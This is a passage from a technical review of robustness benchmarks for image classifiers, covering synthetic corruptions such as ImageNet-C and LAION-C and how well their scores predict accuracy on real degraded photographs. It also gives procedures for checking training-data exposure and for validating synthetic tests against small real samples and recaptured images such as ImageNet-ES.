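LAION-C's distortions are novel because they are unrealistic. No ordinary camera fault turns a picture into a mosaic of other pictures, and a distortion strange enough to be missing from hundreds of millions of web pictures may never occur where a classifier is used. Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a stand-in for unexpected inputs in general. This works only if models that handle mosaics and checkerboards well also handle other unexpected inputs well, which the benchmark itself can't test.

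Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.66. If there were no ties, about 83% of all pairs of models came in the same order on both benchmarks. This suggests that the benchmarks partly measure a common ability, which may simply be general accuracy. The other 17% of pairs came in a different order, which is a reason to run both benchmarks before choosing a model.

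The published comparison is also dated. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. *VLM-RobustBench* is more recent and covers 11 question-answering models. It applies 42 corruptions at three severities and seven other alterations that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Such a long list is more likely to include something unfamiliar, but its length doesn't show which corruptions were new to which model.

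Benchmarks also become less novel as researchers use them. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis. *Back to Source* (2026) uses LAION-C's six distortions to evaluate test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to the pictures it receives during the test. This is a legitimate use, but once a model has adapted to mosaics, they are no longer unseen. If researchers refine their methods to raise LAION-C scores, the distortions gradually become part of development, as happened with ImageNet-C.

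### A procedure for checking exposure

The following steps combine these methods. A team that trained its own classifier can carry out all of them, but a team that bought one may be able to carry out only the first.

1. **Record what the classifier learned from.** List the picture collections, the augmentations with their strengths, any pretrained network or teacher, and any adaptation during use. Include every corruption that influenced the choice of a model, a setting or the moment to stop training.
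2. **Divide the corruptions before looking at any results.** Put corruptions that look alike into the same group, even if they have different causes. Use one group for choosing between versions and keep another for the final test.
3. **Compare the augmentations with the test corruptions.** Calculate the minimal sample distance for each corruption and severity. The number means little on its own, so also calculate it for a corruption that is deliberately part of the training and for one that is plainly unrelated. Look at the closest augmented pictures as well, especially for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.
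4. **Search the training pictures.** Search captions for the names of the corruption and its causes, then look for pictures similar to corrupted test pictures. A general similarity search may return sharp pictures of the same object, so a small classifier trained to detect the corruption may work better. Finally, inspect a random sample by eye.
5. **Measure the effect of exposure.** Train a copy of the classifier on the test corruption, using other photographs, and compare it with the original. A large improvement suggests that the original had little practice. A small one can mean that it had plenty, that it generalises well or that the pictures contain too little information. Discard the copy afterwards.
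6. **Run the final test once.** If the result leads to changes in the classifier, move those corruptions to the validation group and find new ones for the next test.

The random sample in step 4 can reveal exposure but can hardly rule it out. If 3,000 randomly chosen pictures include no example of a corruption, its true share could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In a collection of 400 million pictures, that would be 400,000 examples. The report on the test should therefore describe the evidence for each corruption and avoid calling all of them "unseen":

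| What is known | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| The classifier or its teacher trained on the corruption | "Seen in training" |
| Developers excluded the corruption, but similar augmentations or training pictures exist | "Excluded by name, similar examples in training" |
| Developers had full access to the training data and found nothing similar | "No exposure found", with the methods and sample sizes |
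| The developer has not disclosed the training data | "Exposure unknown" |

If the developer hasn't disclosed the training data, a tester can still report the classifier's accuracy on each corruption. That may be all a buyer needs if the corruptions match those where the classifier will be used. But the tester can't conclude that the classifier generalises to new kinds of damage. The report should give the exact model version, the date of the test, the date each corruption became public, and any answers from the developer about training data and augmentation.

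Testers can make such a test more informative by running the same pictures through a reference network trained only on ImageNet with a published augmentation recipe. This shows how hard the corruptions are for a network whose training is known. Testers can also create new corruptions after the model's release and keep the software and pictures private. The model can't have trained on those pictures, but it may have seen similar effects elsewhere, so the correct label is still "exposure unknown".

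## Checking whether synthetic scores predict results on real images

A synthetic test is worth running if its scores predict something about real degraded photographs. That can mean three different things:

- Classifiers that do better on the synthetic test also do better on real images.
- A training method that improves the synthetic score also improves accuracy on real images.
- A classifier's error rate on the synthetic test is close to its error rate on real images.

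A buyer choosing between finished classifiers needs a reliable ranking. A developer needs to know that improvements on synthetic corruptions carry over to real images, and someone estimating how often a camera system will fail needs the error rate on real images.

A synthetic test can rank classifiers correctly even when its error rates are far from those on real images. Suppose three classifiers have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on a synthetic test and 40%, 60% and 80% on real images. Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 for an exact rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. Here $r$ is 1, because the real error rate is twice the synthetic rate plus 20 percentage points. Yet the best classifier is wrong four times as often on real images as on synthetic ones. Someone who knew the line could use it to predict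 the real error rates, but finding the line requires real images.

Even when synthetic scores rank networks correctly, training that lowers synthetic error may not lower real error. Suppose a small, a medium and a large network have synthetic errors of 50, 40 and 30% and real errors of 60, 50 and 40%. If a developer trains the medium network with added noise, its synthetic error may fall to 30% while its real error stays at 50%. The synthetic test ranked the original three correctly because larger networks do better on both kinds of image, but it would rank the noise-trained network level with the large one, whose real error is 10 percentage points lower.

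### Effective robustness

Good classifiers tend to do well on every test, so high accuracy on difficult photographs may only reflect high accuracy in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The first is right on 80% of ordinary photographs and 75% of shifted ones, and the second is right on 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first, so they would call the first more robust.

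To measure this, they work out how accurate an ordinary network would be on the shifted pictures. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of classifier $f$ on ordinary pictures and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on shifted ones. The baseline $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected from a network with ordinary accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the difference between actual and expected accuracy:

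$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

If the baseline in the example were 70% for the first classifier and 80% for the second, their effective robustness would be +5 and −4 points.

Taori and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from 78 standard networks, trained only on ImageNet and without any special measures for robustness. They converted each accuracy $x$ to its logit, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, and fitted a straight line. The logit gives more weight to gains at high accuracy, where a rise from 98 to 99% halves the errors. The line explained nearly all the variation among standard networks on ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs collected in the same way as the ImageNet test set.

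A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless. One ResNet-50 in the study had trained on defocus blur. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was +1.3 points, but it was right on only 31.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, against 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness,

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f),$$

where $f'$ is the network with the special training and $f$ the same network without it. A useful method should make both numbers positive.

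### New photographs, video frames and hard images

The study tested 204 networks in 213 settings, producing about a billion predictions. The settings included software corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven "natural" shifts, which are sets of pictures that nobody altered for the test. The table shows the correlation between effective robustness on synthetic corruptions and effective robustness on each natural shift. It excludes the standard networks used for the baseline.

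| Natural shift | What it contains | Correlation with robustness to synthetic corruptions ($r$) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected like ImageNet | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames | 0.60 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single frames from YouTube videos | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | An error on any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames counts | 0.65 |
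| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | The same, for YouTube videos | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-A | Web pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.02 |

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness often transfers little or not at all from synthetic to natural shifts. For example, combining DeepAugment and AugMix raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the corruptions from 41.6 to 58.3%, but raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only from −0.8 to −0.1 points. Training on far more images was the main exception, but at best it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

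These results provide little evidence about how classifiers perform on images from bad cameras, because most of the shifts have little to do with image quality. Nobody chose the pictures in ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet for being dark, noisy or out of focus. There is no obvious reason why training a classifier to tolerate noise would help it recognize a chair lying on its side in a sharp photograph. ImageNet-A contains images that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

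Video frames come closest to camera degradation, since they often contain motion blur and compression, and the correlations for them are much higher. Some gains from training on synthetic corruptions also carried over to these frames. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy on the single YouTube frames by 6.3 points and gave it an effective robustness of 5.4. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 4.0 points. Taori and colleagues do not establish why, and they note that such gains were not consistent across the other natural shifts. The YouTube set has only 2,530 pictures, and its classes match ImageNet's poorly.

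No single corruption predicted results on all seven natural shifts, and averaging the corruptions hides correlations of opposite sign. Robustness to JPEG compression, applied in memory, had a correlation of 0.80 with results on the worst-frame test of ImageNet-Vid-Robust but 0.04 with results on ImageNetV2. For fog, the worst-frame correlation was −0.59, so networks that handled synthetic fog unusually well tended to be less steady across video frames.

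The correlation also depends on which version of a corruption is used. Between scores on defocus blur and scores on ObjectNet, it was −0.04 for blur applied in memory and 0.39 for the released JPEG files.

Robustness to a corruption can predict effective robustness on real images even if training on that corruption doesn't produce it. In the released files, robustness to the brightness corruption had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the highest for any corruption. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2.

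### A thousand blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested the link between synthetic and real corruptions more directly. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They compared errors on these Real Blurry Images with the average error across the four blur corruptions in ImageNet-C and their severities.

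| Network | Synthetic blur error (%) | Real blur error (%) | Gain on synthetic blur (points) | Gain on real blur (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 | – | – |
| + pretraining on about 14 million pictures | 59 | 54.8 | 6 | 3.9 |
| + attention module | 62 | 56.5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| + adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 | −9 | −12.9 |
| + speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 3 | 1.8 |
| + style transfer | 61 | 56.7 | 4 | 2.0 |
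| + AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 11 | 4.3 |
| + DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 20 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-152 (larger network) | 58 | 54.3 | 7 | 4.4 |

Every method that helped on synthetic blur also helped on real blur, and adversarial training, the one method that hurt, hurt on both. The two columns of errors have a correlation of 0.87, or 0.94 without the adversarially trained network. (In the published table, the four separate blur scores for ResNet-152 are errors relative to AlexNet, while its average of 58% is an ordinary error rate.)

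The size of the gains carried over less well. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the synthetic error by 20 points but the real error by only 7. The larger network and the pretrained one kept more than 60% of their synthetic gains on real photographs, compared with 35 to 45% for the networks that used AugMix, DeepAugment or both. AugMix beat the larger network by 4 points on the synthetic scores, but the two were practically tied on real blur. These results are consistent with augmentation partly preparing a network for the benchmark's particular kinds of blur, but ten networks are too few to confirm it.

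The synthetic and real error rates themselves matched only roughly. The synthetic test overestimated the plain ResNet-50's real error by 6 points and underestimated the best network's by almost 7. Even this rough match was partly luck, because the five severity levels were arbitrary and their average difficulty happened to be close to that of the Flickr photographs. Harder or milder levels would have raised or lowered every synthetic error rate.

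With 1,000 photographs, an error rate near 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing networks on the same photographs is somewhat more precise. If one network is right and the other wrong on 20% of them, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Chance is then very unlikely to explain the 7-point gain, but it could easily explain the 1.8-point difference for speckle noise and the gap between AugMix and DeepAugment, which is only two photographs.

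The way the photographs were found also limits the result. People noticed the blur in these pictures, wrote about it and still chose to upload them, so deliberate artistic blur may be more common here than in pictures from a warehouse camera. The collection has no sharp versions of the same scenes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the error comes from blur and how much from unusual objects or compositions.

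Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless call ImageNet-C a proxy for real-world robustness in general. Their photographs support this for blur, one of the benchmark's four corruption families, but do not test noise, weather or compression. Basart, a co-author, later included the same results in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), so the thesis does not provide a second experiment.

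Another collection in the same paper, StreetView StoreFronts, tests the effect of changing the camera. Networks sort pictures of shop fronts into 20 types of business. They were trained on pictures taken in 2019 with a new camera system, and one of the test sets came from an older system. The plain ResNet-50's error rose only from 27.2% to 28.6% on the older camera's pictures. AugMix's error on those pictures was 28.0%, but DeepAugment's was 31.2%, although DeepAugment had helped on blurry photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues found no obvious visual difference between the two camera systems, so the pictures may hardly have been degraded. Still, the result shows that a method that makes a network more robust to blur can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures from another camera.

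### Similarity as an explanation

The two papers seem to contradict each other, and their authors thought so too. Mintun and colleagues suggest that each paper's findings may hold for the images it used. Gains on a synthetic corruption would then carry over to a real one if a neural network represents the two similarly, but probably not otherwise. Software blur is much more like the blur in a Flickr photograph than like the difference between ImageNet and ObjectNet.

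The idea also fits the higher correlations for video frames, but Mintun and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation and did not study real corruptions. A more convincing test would measure the similarity first, predict which gains would transfer, and then check. Their minimal sample distance could measure the similarity, but it requires a clean original, which a naturally blurred photograph seldom has. Photographing the same scene twice or recapturing a known picture would provide one.

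How useful synthetic scores appear also depends on which networks are compared. Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions. Across all types of network, corruption robustness and effective robustness on ImageNet-R had a correlation of only 0.35. The correlation was 0.76 among networks that used robustness techniques other than adversarial training.

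### Choosing corruptions that predict better

If some corruptions predict real results better than others, a different selection might improve the benchmark. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 candidates and measured which ones overlap. For each pair of corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they trained one ResNet-18 on $c_1$, called $m_1$, one on $c_2$, called $m_2$, and a standard network $s$ on clean pictures only. Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of network $m$ on corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. The overlapping score is

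$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the gain on one corruption from training on the other, divided by the gain from training on the first directly. If training on noise improves results on blur by 20% as much as training on blur does, and training on blur improves results on noise by 40% as much as training on noise does, the score is the average, 0.3.

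A clustering program then sorted the 40 corruptions into six groups according to their patterns of overlap. Five of them correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. To check the groups, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 other networks lost on each corruption. The average correlation between the losses on two corruptions was 0.67 when both came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups.

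Next, they assembled thousands of random benchmarks and compared how much accuracy the 21 networks lost on each one with how much the networks lost on five natural datasets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

| Synthetic benchmark | Corruptions | Average correlation with the five natural collections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 corruptions from each of 2 groups | 6 | 0.668 |
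| 2 from each of 3 groups | 6 | 0.694 |
| 1 from each of 6 groups | 6 | 0.716 |
| 3 from each of 4 groups | 12 | 0.720 |
| 2 from each of 6 groups | 12 | 0.740 |
| 3 from each of 6 groups | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Among benchmarks with the same number of corruptions, those covering more corruption groups better predicted results on real images. Larger benchmarks and those balanced across groups also predicted better. Replacing corruptions in the 12-corruption benchmark until some groups dominated lowered the average correlation from 0.740 to 0.680. Laugros and colleagues propose ImageNet-Syn2Nat as a ready-made selection. It has three corruptions from each group, chosen to overlap as little as possible, and its average correlation is 0.748.

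The improvement over ImageNet-C is modest and uneven. ImageNet-Syn2Nat predicted losses better on ImageNet-R (a correlation of 0.691 against 0.565), ImageNet-A (0.726 against 0.642) and the sketches, about equally well on ObjectNet, and worse on ImageNetV2 (0.794 against 0.857). With 21 networks, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so a different set of networks could change which benchmark predicts better. The researchers used the same five datasets to work out what makes a good selection and to show that their selection works.

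General accuracy may explain part of these correlations. Laugros and colleagues compare raw losses and say that the networks' clean accuracies are similar enough to allow this. But their set includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and in Taori and colleagues' testbed a network of that type classifies only 62% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, 14 points fewer than a standard one. Taori and colleagues found low correlations with ImageNetV2 after they removed the part of the results that clean accuracy predicts, so their findings do not contradict the high correlations reported here.

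For camera damage, the method is more useful than the list it produced. None of the five natural collections focuses on camera faults, and spatial changes such as rotation are probably on the list because objects in those collections appear in unusual positions. A tester could repeat the procedure with real pictures that are noisy or badly focused, and might get a different list.

Models can rank differently on corruptions that sound similar. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, compared model rankings for all 253 pairs of its corruptions. Only eight pairs had a rank correlation of 0.80 or more. At least in crowd counting, dropping a corruption because another seems to cover it can therefore remove information.

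### Synthetic and real weather on the road

The most direct comparison of synthetic and real weather comes from segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in typical weather. They tested them on the 500 Cityscapes validation pictures, altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow.

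Each network's score was its mean intersection over union, which is an average over all classes. For each class, the number of pixels that the network correctly labelled as that class is divided by the number that have that label in the network's output, the true labels or both.

| Synthetic score | Real score | Correlation ($r$) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
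| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The ranges are calculated for 26 independent networks, the number of network combinations listed for Cityscapes. Many of these combinations share a design, so the true ranges are wider.

A corruption's name was a poor guide to how well it predicted results in real conditions. Synthetic snow looked quite different from real snow, but the networks ranked in much the same order on both. Synthetic frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the scene, predicted results in real fog better than synthetic fog did, although the ranges overlap. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes pictures lighter and reproduces neither the noise nor the lost shadow detail of a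 dark scene.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks and that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison and reaches the same conclusion. The correlations don't justify giving up real photographs, least of all for fog and night. They also concern only how the networks rank. Synthetic and real scores could differ by any amount and still have a correlation of 0.759. The comparison also did not test whether a training method that helps on one kind of image helps on the other.

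The comparison uses only severity 3, which Agnihotri and colleagues chose because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They leave other severities to future work. Rankings can change with severity, so a different level of synthetic fog might have matched real fog better or worse. Real fog also varies in density from image to image.

General quality is a more serious problem. The networks range from the U-Net of 2015 to large designs from 2023, and newer networks are usually better in any weather. Two scores can correlate strongly just because both follow accuracy on clean pictures. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ are their correlations with the clean score, the correlation that remains after allowing for clean accuracy is

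$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the synthetic and real-image scores each had a correlation of 0.85 with the clean score. Adjusting for the clean score would reduce the correlation between them from 0.759 to 0.13. The published correlations are not adjusted this way. A buyer may not mind, since a network that is better at everything is still the better choice. But the corruption test adds nothing if the clean score predicts the ranking on real images equally well.

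The figures also don't apply to classifiers. In thick fog, a segmentation network loses points for every distant car and pedestrian it fails to outline, while a classifier may only have to name one large object in the foreground. The ACDC scores reflect differences in streets and recordings as well as weather.

### The same pictures in both tests

Many of these difficulties arise because the synthetic and real tests use different pictures. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) avoids this by testing classifiers on synthetic and real versions of the same pictures. It takes 1,000 ImageNet pictures, five from each of 200 classes, and applies 18 synthetic conditions to each (nine corruptions at severities 2 and 4). It also uses real photographs of these pictures, displayed on a screen (54 conditions) and printed (162 conditions). The study covers 44 models in ten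 groups, including models trained on pictures with captions.

Because the original pictures are the same, harder objects or unusual backgrounds can't explain a difference between the synthetic and real results. The study also has a second synthetic set, made from 10,000 other ImageNet pictures, to show how much the results change when only the pictures change. It classes real conditions as mild if the models' average accuracy is at least 40%, severe if it is 20 to 40% and extreme if it is below 20%. Setting these groups on one part of the pictures and evaluating on another prevents the same chance results from affecting both the grouping and the evaluation.

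Recaptured pictures are photographs of flat images, so they include real lens, sensor and processing effects but don't show how fog and blur change with distance.

Another approach is to make the synthetic pictures statistically similar to real ones. *CrowdCC* adjusted its synthetic rain and snow using labelled photographs of real weather. Each severity had to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on selected measures of appearance. This rules out implausibly strong or weak settings, but the paper warns that matching appearance doesn't test whether robustness rankings transfer to naturally captured weather. That warning matters because, in the road-scene results, the snow that best predicted real results did not look realistic.

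Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and images from their generator. The network became more accurate on real photographs that differ from ImageNet's, and lost little accuracy on ImageNet itself. This is evidence that training on generated images can help, but it doesn't show that a score on generated images predicts a score on real ones.

### Checking a synthetic test on a small real sample

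A team can use a few hundred real pictures from the intended camera to check how far to trust its synthetic test. This sample is too small to replace the synthetic test, but it can reveal a wrong ranking of classifiers or a large error in the predicted failure rate.

1. Write down what the synthetic score is for: ranking finished classifiers, choosing a training method or estimating an error rate. Decide in advance how large a disagreement would be too large.
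2. Gather real pictures of each important degradation, with clean pictures of the same objects where possible. Choose them by their conditions and never by whether a classifier gets them wrong, or the sample will have the same distortion as ImageNet-A. Ask people to confirm that the objects are still recognizable.
3. Divide the pictures into two halves, keeping all pictures of the same object or scene together. Use one half to adjust the synthetic corruptions and the other for the final comparison.
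4. Select ten or more classifiers, including several with similar clean accuracy. Add pairs that differ only in the training method under consideration.
5. Run every classifier on the clean, synthetic and real pictures, using the same list of labels each time. Keep the result for every picture as well as the averages.
6. Compare the rankings separately for each degradation. Check whether the synthetic score predicts the real ranking better than clean accuracy does, either with the formula for the remaining correlation or by comparing only classifiers of similar clean accuracy.
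7. For each pair from step 4, compare the gain on synthetic pictures with the gain on real ones.
8. Subtract the synthetic error rate from the real one for each classifier. If the difference is large but steady, the first half of the pictures can supply a correction or a better severity setting, and the second half can test it.
9. Calculate error ranges by resampling whole scenes, since ten photographs of the same mug are not ten independent tests. Resample the classifiers too when the result is a correlation.

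Ten classifiers give only a rough estimate of a correlation. If $r$ is 0.76 in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.94. With 26 classifiers and the same $r$, it would narrow to about 0.53 to 0.89. Adding classifiers is usually easier than adding photographs, but ten versions of the same network add much less information than ten different designs.

Comparing two classifiers on the same pictures requires fewer pictures than estimating either error rate. Suppose a team has 400 independent real pictures in the second half. The old classifier is wrong on 120 of them, an error of 30%, with a 95% range of about 4.5 points either way. The new classifier is wrong on 100. Only the old one is wrong on 40 pictures, and only the new one is wrong on 20. The new classifier is 5 points better, with a 95% range of about 1 to 9 points. If the synthetic test had predicted a gain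 of 15 points, the team would know that the new training method helps on real pictures but the synthetic test exaggerates the benefit.

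## Photographing test images under controlled light and camera settings

Checking a synthetic test requires labelled photographs with real camera damage, which are slow to collect. A faster method is recapture, in which a tester displays or prints an already labelled picture and photographs it. The label stays valid, the tester controls the light and camera settings, and the noise, processing and compression come from a real camera. But the screen or paper also changes the picture, sometimes enough to determine a test's result.

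### Building ImageNet-ES

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, describe ImageNet-ES, a collection of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The letters stand for environment and sensor. They built it as follows:

1. They picked ten random pictures from each of 200 ImageNet classes, all larger than 375 by 500 pixels. Half of the pictures went into a validation set and half into a test set.
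2. They lined a small room with blackout fabric. In it they put a 55-inch television, a Canon camera one metre in front of the screen and two ceiling lamps halfway between them.
3. A computer showed each picture on the screen and photographed it with the lamps on and with the lamps off. Each time, it took five shots with automatic exposure and one shot for each combination of manual settings (27 combinations for test pictures, 64 for validation pictures).
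4. The computer paused for one second between camera settings, seven seconds between lighting conditions and ten seconds between pictures. It also logged every shot.
5. To find the picture within each photograph, the researchers photographed an easily recognizable reference image, measured its position on the screen and calculated the position of the other pictures from their sizes. They then cropped each photograph, leaving a small margin.
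6. They combined all the shots of a picture with the original in one large image. Three reviewers checked all 2,000 of these for bad crops, missing shots and wrong labels. A complaint from one reviewer was enough for a correction or, if necessary, a new photograph.

The test set contains 1,000 × 2 × (5 + 27) = 64,000 photographs, and the validation set contains 1,000 × 2 × (5 + 64) = 138,000. The pauses alone must have added up to more than two days.

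The manual settings in the test set combine three ISO values, which control how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal, with three shutter speeds and three apertures. Until the sensor saturates, the brightness of the photograph is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{ISO}\times t}{N^2},$$

where $t$ is the exposure time and $N$ the f-number of the aperture. The brightest combination is about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. The table shows some of the accuracies that Baek and colleagues list for an ordinary ResNet-50 with the lamps on, next to the brightness calculated from this formula.

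| ISO | Shutter speed (s) | Aperture | Relative brightness | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1/1000 | f/16 | 0.006 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 1/1000 | f/5 | 0.06 | 57.9 |
| 250 | 1/60 | f/5 | 1 | 79.0 |
| 16,000 | 1/1000 | f/9 | 1.2 | 79.3 |
| 250 | 1/4 | f/16 | 1.5 | 79.3 |
| 2,000 | 1/4 | f/16 | 12 | 53.1 |
| 250 | 1/4 | f/5 | 15 | 49.1 |
| 16,000 | 1/60 | f/9 | 20 | 40.8 |
| 16,000 | 1/4 | f/5 | 960 | 0.6 |

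Accuracy follows brightness closely, and it hardly matters which setting produced the brightness. At similar brightness, the network did as well at ISO 16,000 as at ISO 250, although the higher setting produces much more noise. The screen is also flat and still, so a wide aperture can't put the background out of focus and a slow shutter can't blur a moving object. ImageNet-ES therefore mainly tests classifiers on pictures that are too dark or too bright, and a good score is weak evidence that a classifier can handle noise, motion blur or poor focus.

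Few photographers would choose settings that produce an almost black or almost white picture, but the average over all 27 settings gives these the same weight as sensible exposures. The average is therefore not an estimate of accuracy in use.

### Fine-tuning on software distortions and on real captures

Baek and colleagues found that detectors of unfamiliar inputs performed poorly on these photographs. They also tested whether software augmentation prepares a network for real changes of light and exposure. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies of it on the 1,000 validation pictures. All copies used random cropping and mirroring. "Basic" augmentation added random changes of colour and tone, and "strong" augmentation added those changes plus DeepAugment and AugMix. For three of the copies, the researchers replaced half of the training pictures with photographs from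 the ImageNet-ES validation set, leaving out settings at which the average LPIPS distance from the original was above 0.8.

| Augmentation | Real captures in training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | ImageNet-ES accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and mirroring only | No | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic | No | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Strong | No | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping and mirroring only | Yes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
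| Basic | Yes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Strong | Yes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to the basic augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on real captures raised ImageNet-ES accuracy by 4.1 to 6.2 points.

The drop of 1.3 points is only weak evidence that strong augmentation does harm, because the paper gives a single figure for each recipe and the test photographs show only 1,000 different pictures. Kim, Baek and Kim (2026), in *ImageNet-sES*, repeated the experiment in the same laboratory with 800 training pictures. Strong augmentation again raised ImageNet-C accuracy, from 51.3 to 57.9%, while ImageNet-ES accuracy hardly changed, from 50.0 to 49.6%. On a later collection of photographed prints, accuracy rose slightly, from 12.1 to 12.5%. In all three comparisons, little or none of the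 gain on synthetic corruptions carried over to real captures.

The experiment shows that training on real captures helps with new pictures taken in the same setup, but it did not include a second camera. Although the training and test photographs show different pictures, they come from the same room, screen, lamps and camera, with settings in much the same range. The network had therefore trained on similar examples, so the test corruptions do not count as unseen. On ImageNet-C, training on real captures changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

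The choice of which bad captures to exclude mattered less. With cropping and mirroring only, raising the LPIPS limit to 1.0 gave an ImageNet-ES accuracy of 56.3%, and lowering it to 0.6 gave 53.9%. (The supplement's text describes the first of these changes as a decline, but its table shows a small rise.)

Kim and colleagues also tested a way to make training pictures with fewer real captures. For each of the 128 combinations of light and settings in the validation set, they trained a network on 200 captures to imitate that combination's look. They applied these networks to 800 other ImageNet pictures. Training on the imitations raised ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6% to 54.7%, almost as high as training on real captures (55.5%). Like the real captures, the imitations are limited because they reproduce one particular setup.

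### A published network that did better

Another result in the 2024 paper seems to contradict the fine-tuning experiment. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 61.4% accuracy over the manual settings of ImageNet-ES, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It was only 0.7 points better on the original ImageNet files, so general accuracy explains little of the difference.

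Most of the advantage came from badly exposed pictures. At ISO 250, 1/60 of a second and f/5, with the lamps on, the released network led the ordinary network by less than 5 percentage points. At a much darker setting (ISO 250, 1/1000 of a second and f/9), it classified 54.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 18.9% for the ordinary network.

Differences in training may explain why the same augmentations helped one network and not the other. The fine-tuned network went through 1,000 pictures ten times in batches of 256, which is only about 40 weight updates if each pass used every picture once. The released network trained on the entire ImageNet training set, using both clean pictures and distorted copies. *AugMix* (2019) also used a standard full training scheme for its ResNet-50.

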